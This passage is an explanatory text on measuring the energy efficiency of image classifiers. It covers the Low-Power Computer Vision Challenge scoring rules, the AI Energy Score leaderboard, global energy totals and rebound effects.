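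The ImageNet winner may also depend on which 1,000 pictures were used for the test. On those pictures, the distilled TinyViT-11M scored 83.8% and the larger TinyViT-21M scored 83.0%. On the full validation set, TinyViT-21M scores 84.8% and TinyViT-11M scores 83.2%. With the full-set accuracies and the same measured energy, TinyViT-21M would have had the higher SAM on both devices.

The device does matter, even when models are compared by energy use rather than by a score. Among models with at least 80% accuracy, PoolFormerV2-S24 uses the least energy on the Jetson, 14% less than the distilled TinyViT-5M, but on the laptop it uses 42% more than TinyViT-5M. Some of the laptop differences may reflect time spent waiting, since every model took between 21 and 34 seconds to process the 1,000 pictures, and EfficientViT-B1 was slower than models that perform nine times as many operations.

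Reporting accuracy and energy separately avoids most of these problems. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) recommends plotting accuracy against several measures of resource use, with hardware and other conditions held as constant as possible. Dehghani and colleagues add that efficiency claims should cover only the exact setup tested. The accuracy-energy frontier on such a plot shows which models are worth considering, and readers can decide how much extra energy a gain in accuracy justifies.

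### The Low-Power Image Recognition Challenge

A competition needs a single winner, so its organisers must choose a score. *Low-Power Computer Vision* (Alyamkin, Ardi and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules of the original track of the Low-Power Image Recognition Challenge, which began in 2015. Teams connected their own hardware to the organisers' computer, which supplied the pictures. They had ten minutes to find and outline objects from 200 classes while a meter recorded the energy used. The score was accuracy divided by watt-hours.

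Accuracy here is mean average precision, a measure for object detection that runs from 0 to 1, so the figures aren't comparable with top-1 accuracy. The champions' results were as follows:

| Year | Accuracy | Energy (Wh) | Score | Relative to 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 0.030 | 1.634 | 0.018 | 1.0 |
| 2016 | 0.035 | 0.789 | 0.044 | 2.4 |
| 2017 | 0.248 | 2.082 | 0.119 | 6.6 |
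| 2018, standard hardware | 0.390 | 1.540 | 0.253 | 13.9 |
| 2018, own hardware | 0.183 | 0.412 | 0.445 | 24.5 |

The score rose more than 24-fold in three years. Accuracy contributed a factor of about 6 and energy a factor of about 4. The number of pictures rose from 5,000 in 2015 to 20,000 in 2016 and stayed there, which makes 2016 a better starting point for comparison. The score rose tenfold in the two years after 2016.

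The 2018 champion on standard hardware finished all 20,000 pictures, which works out at 0.28 J each.

The own-hardware track that year ranked entries by accuracy divided by energy. The champion had an accuracy of 0.183 and scored 0.445. One of the two runners-up was about twice as accurate, at 0.375, but it used 0.946 Wh and scored 0.397. The champion won despite its low accuracy because it used much less energy. A minimum accuracy of 0.2 would have excluded it.

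A new track in 2018 tested ImageNet classification on a Pixel 2 phone, with a limit of 30 milliseconds per image. Teams made 128 submissions online within two weeks. The organisers scored speed instead of energy. Alyamkin and colleagues argue that faster models usually use less energy on the same hardware. They also report that the number of multiply-adds predicted speed poorly in this range.

The competition, now called the Low-Power Computer Vision Challenge, used a different formula for classification in 2025, as *Evaluation of Winning Solutions of 2025 Low Power Computer Vision Challenge* (2026) explains. Models had to run in under 10 milliseconds on a recent phone chip, and the score was

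score = accuracy ÷ max(time in milliseconds ÷ 2, 1)

Time has no effect on the score below 2 milliseconds, but the penalty above that is steep. A model that takes 2.5 milliseconds needs 100% accuracy to tie with one that reaches 80% in 2 milliseconds. The formula therefore works almost like a 2-millisecond limit. The organisers' baseline, a MobileNetV2, took only 0.42 milliseconds, so a team could take nearly five times as long without losing a point, which is an odd incentive for a track in a low-power contest.

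Qualcomm (2026) lists the challenge's 2026 tracks as image-to-text retrieval, video action recognition and the detection of AI-generated images, none of which is ordinary image classification. ECV Workshop's *9th Workshop on Efficient Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2026) still includes energy consumption, along with speed and memory, in what the challenge is meant to improve.

### AI Energy Score

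MLPerf measures the power of whole systems running a few fixed networks. AI Energy Score, a public leaderboard, compares many models on the same task and lists the GPU energy each uses for 1,000 requests. It covers 23 image classifiers, all tested in February 2025:

| Model | Wh per 1,000 images | J per image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.39 | 1.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.41 | 1.5 |
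| ConvNeXt-T | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.58 | 2.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B, 384 pixels | 1.12 | 4.0 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 1.85 | 6.7 |

ConvNeXt-B at 384 pixels uses 39% less energy than EfficientNet-B7, although it needs about a fifth more operations. A ranking by operations would therefore put EfficientNet-B7 first. ConvNeXt-B is also 2.5 points more accurate (86.8% versus 84.3%), partly because it was trained on extra images.

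The leaderboard ranks models by energy use but doesn't list accuracy, so a visitor can't see that the ConvNeXt is better on both. A program that labelled every image "goldfish" would rank first because it would use almost no energy. Schwartz and colleagues criticised other leaderboards for the opposite omission, reporting accuracy without efficiency.

The list's absolute figures are high. In it, ResNet-50 uses about 160 times as much energy per image as in the best MLPerf result, and slightly less than MobileNetV2, which performs a thirteenth as many operations. Both results would be expected if the GPU processed images one at a time and spent most of its time waiting. The list may therefore be a poor guide to energy use in a busy service, especially for small models.

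Each model also gets one to five stars. The ratings match a rule that divides the range between the lowest and highest energy in each task into five equal parts. This gives the model that uses the most energy the same influence as N has in the weighted score. In text classification, one very large model uses 27.79 Wh per 1,000 requests, so models that use 4.13 Wh and 0.22 Wh both get five stars, although the first uses about 19 times as much energy as the second.

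### The number of images

A per-image score can't show how much electricity image classification uses in total:

total energy = energy per image × number of images

Desislavov and colleagues find that accuracy can keep rising at almost constant energy, but they say the main limitation of this finding is that it assumes constant use. They compare AI to cars, which have become more efficient over two decades while their number has grown.

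If every person had one image classified per second, day and night, even the most demanding classifiers surveyed would use less energy per person than the 100 J per second the human body uses. The average American uses roughly another 10,000 J per second, including heating, transport and electricity.

Total energy use depends heavily on the model. If 8 billion people each classified one image per second, ViT-G/14 would use about 2,800 TWh a year, at an estimated 40 J per image. ResNet-50 on a well-tuned data-centre system would use 0.6 TWh, at 0.0087 J per image. For comparison, Google used 25.3 TWh of electricity in 2023, according to figures collected by Yang and colleagues.

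One image per second is also a low rate for a machine. Desislavov and colleagues mention self-driving cars and surveillance cameras, which may classify many frames per second. At 30 frames per second, ViT-G/14 would draw 1,200 W per camera and ResNet-50 about a quarter of a watt. That makes ViT-G/14 impractical to run continuously on an ordinary security camera, whereas ResNet-50 uses little enough power to be installed everywhere.

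### Does efficiency increase use?

Economists use the term "rebound" for the part of a saving that is lost because the saving makes something cheaper and people use more of it. If energy per image halves and the number of images rises by 40%, total energy falls to 70% of what it was. The expected saving was 50% and the actual saving is 30%, so the rebound is 40% of the expected saving. If the rebound exceeds 100%, total energy use rises.

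The size of the rebound depends on how much the full cost of a classification falls. If electricity makes up a tenth of that cost, halving electricity use alone makes a classification only 5% cheaper, which is unlikely to double the number of classifications. But a more efficient model usually processes more images per second on the same card, so the operator needs fewer cards and the full cost can fall almost in proportion to energy use. A rebound is more plausible in that case, or when efficiency makes a new use possible, such as classification on a battery-powered device.

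The evidence that efficiency gains increase total energy use is circumstantial. Google's electricity use grew by 21% a year from 2013 to 2023, while chips and models both became much more efficient. Meta's rose from 4.9 TWh in 2018 to 15.0 TWh in 2023. Yang and colleagues give that as 32% a year, but the two totals imply 25%. Efficiency gains didn't stop total use from rising, but they didn't necessarily cause the rise, since both companies also gained users and added services.

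Image classification can only have been a small part of Google's energy use. From 2019 to 2021, inference of all kinds took 60% of the company's machine-learning energy, or 6–9% of its total energy, and image classifiers accounted for an unknown fraction of that. Measuring a rebound, meaning extra use caused by better efficiency, would require knowing how many images people would have classified if energy use per image had stayed the same.

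Self-driving cars may become the clearest case of lower energy per image leading to higher total energy use. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that widespread adoption of these cars could use as much electricity as all the data centres of the time combined. The cars' computers would run vision networks continuously, which is practical only because the energy per image has fallen so far.
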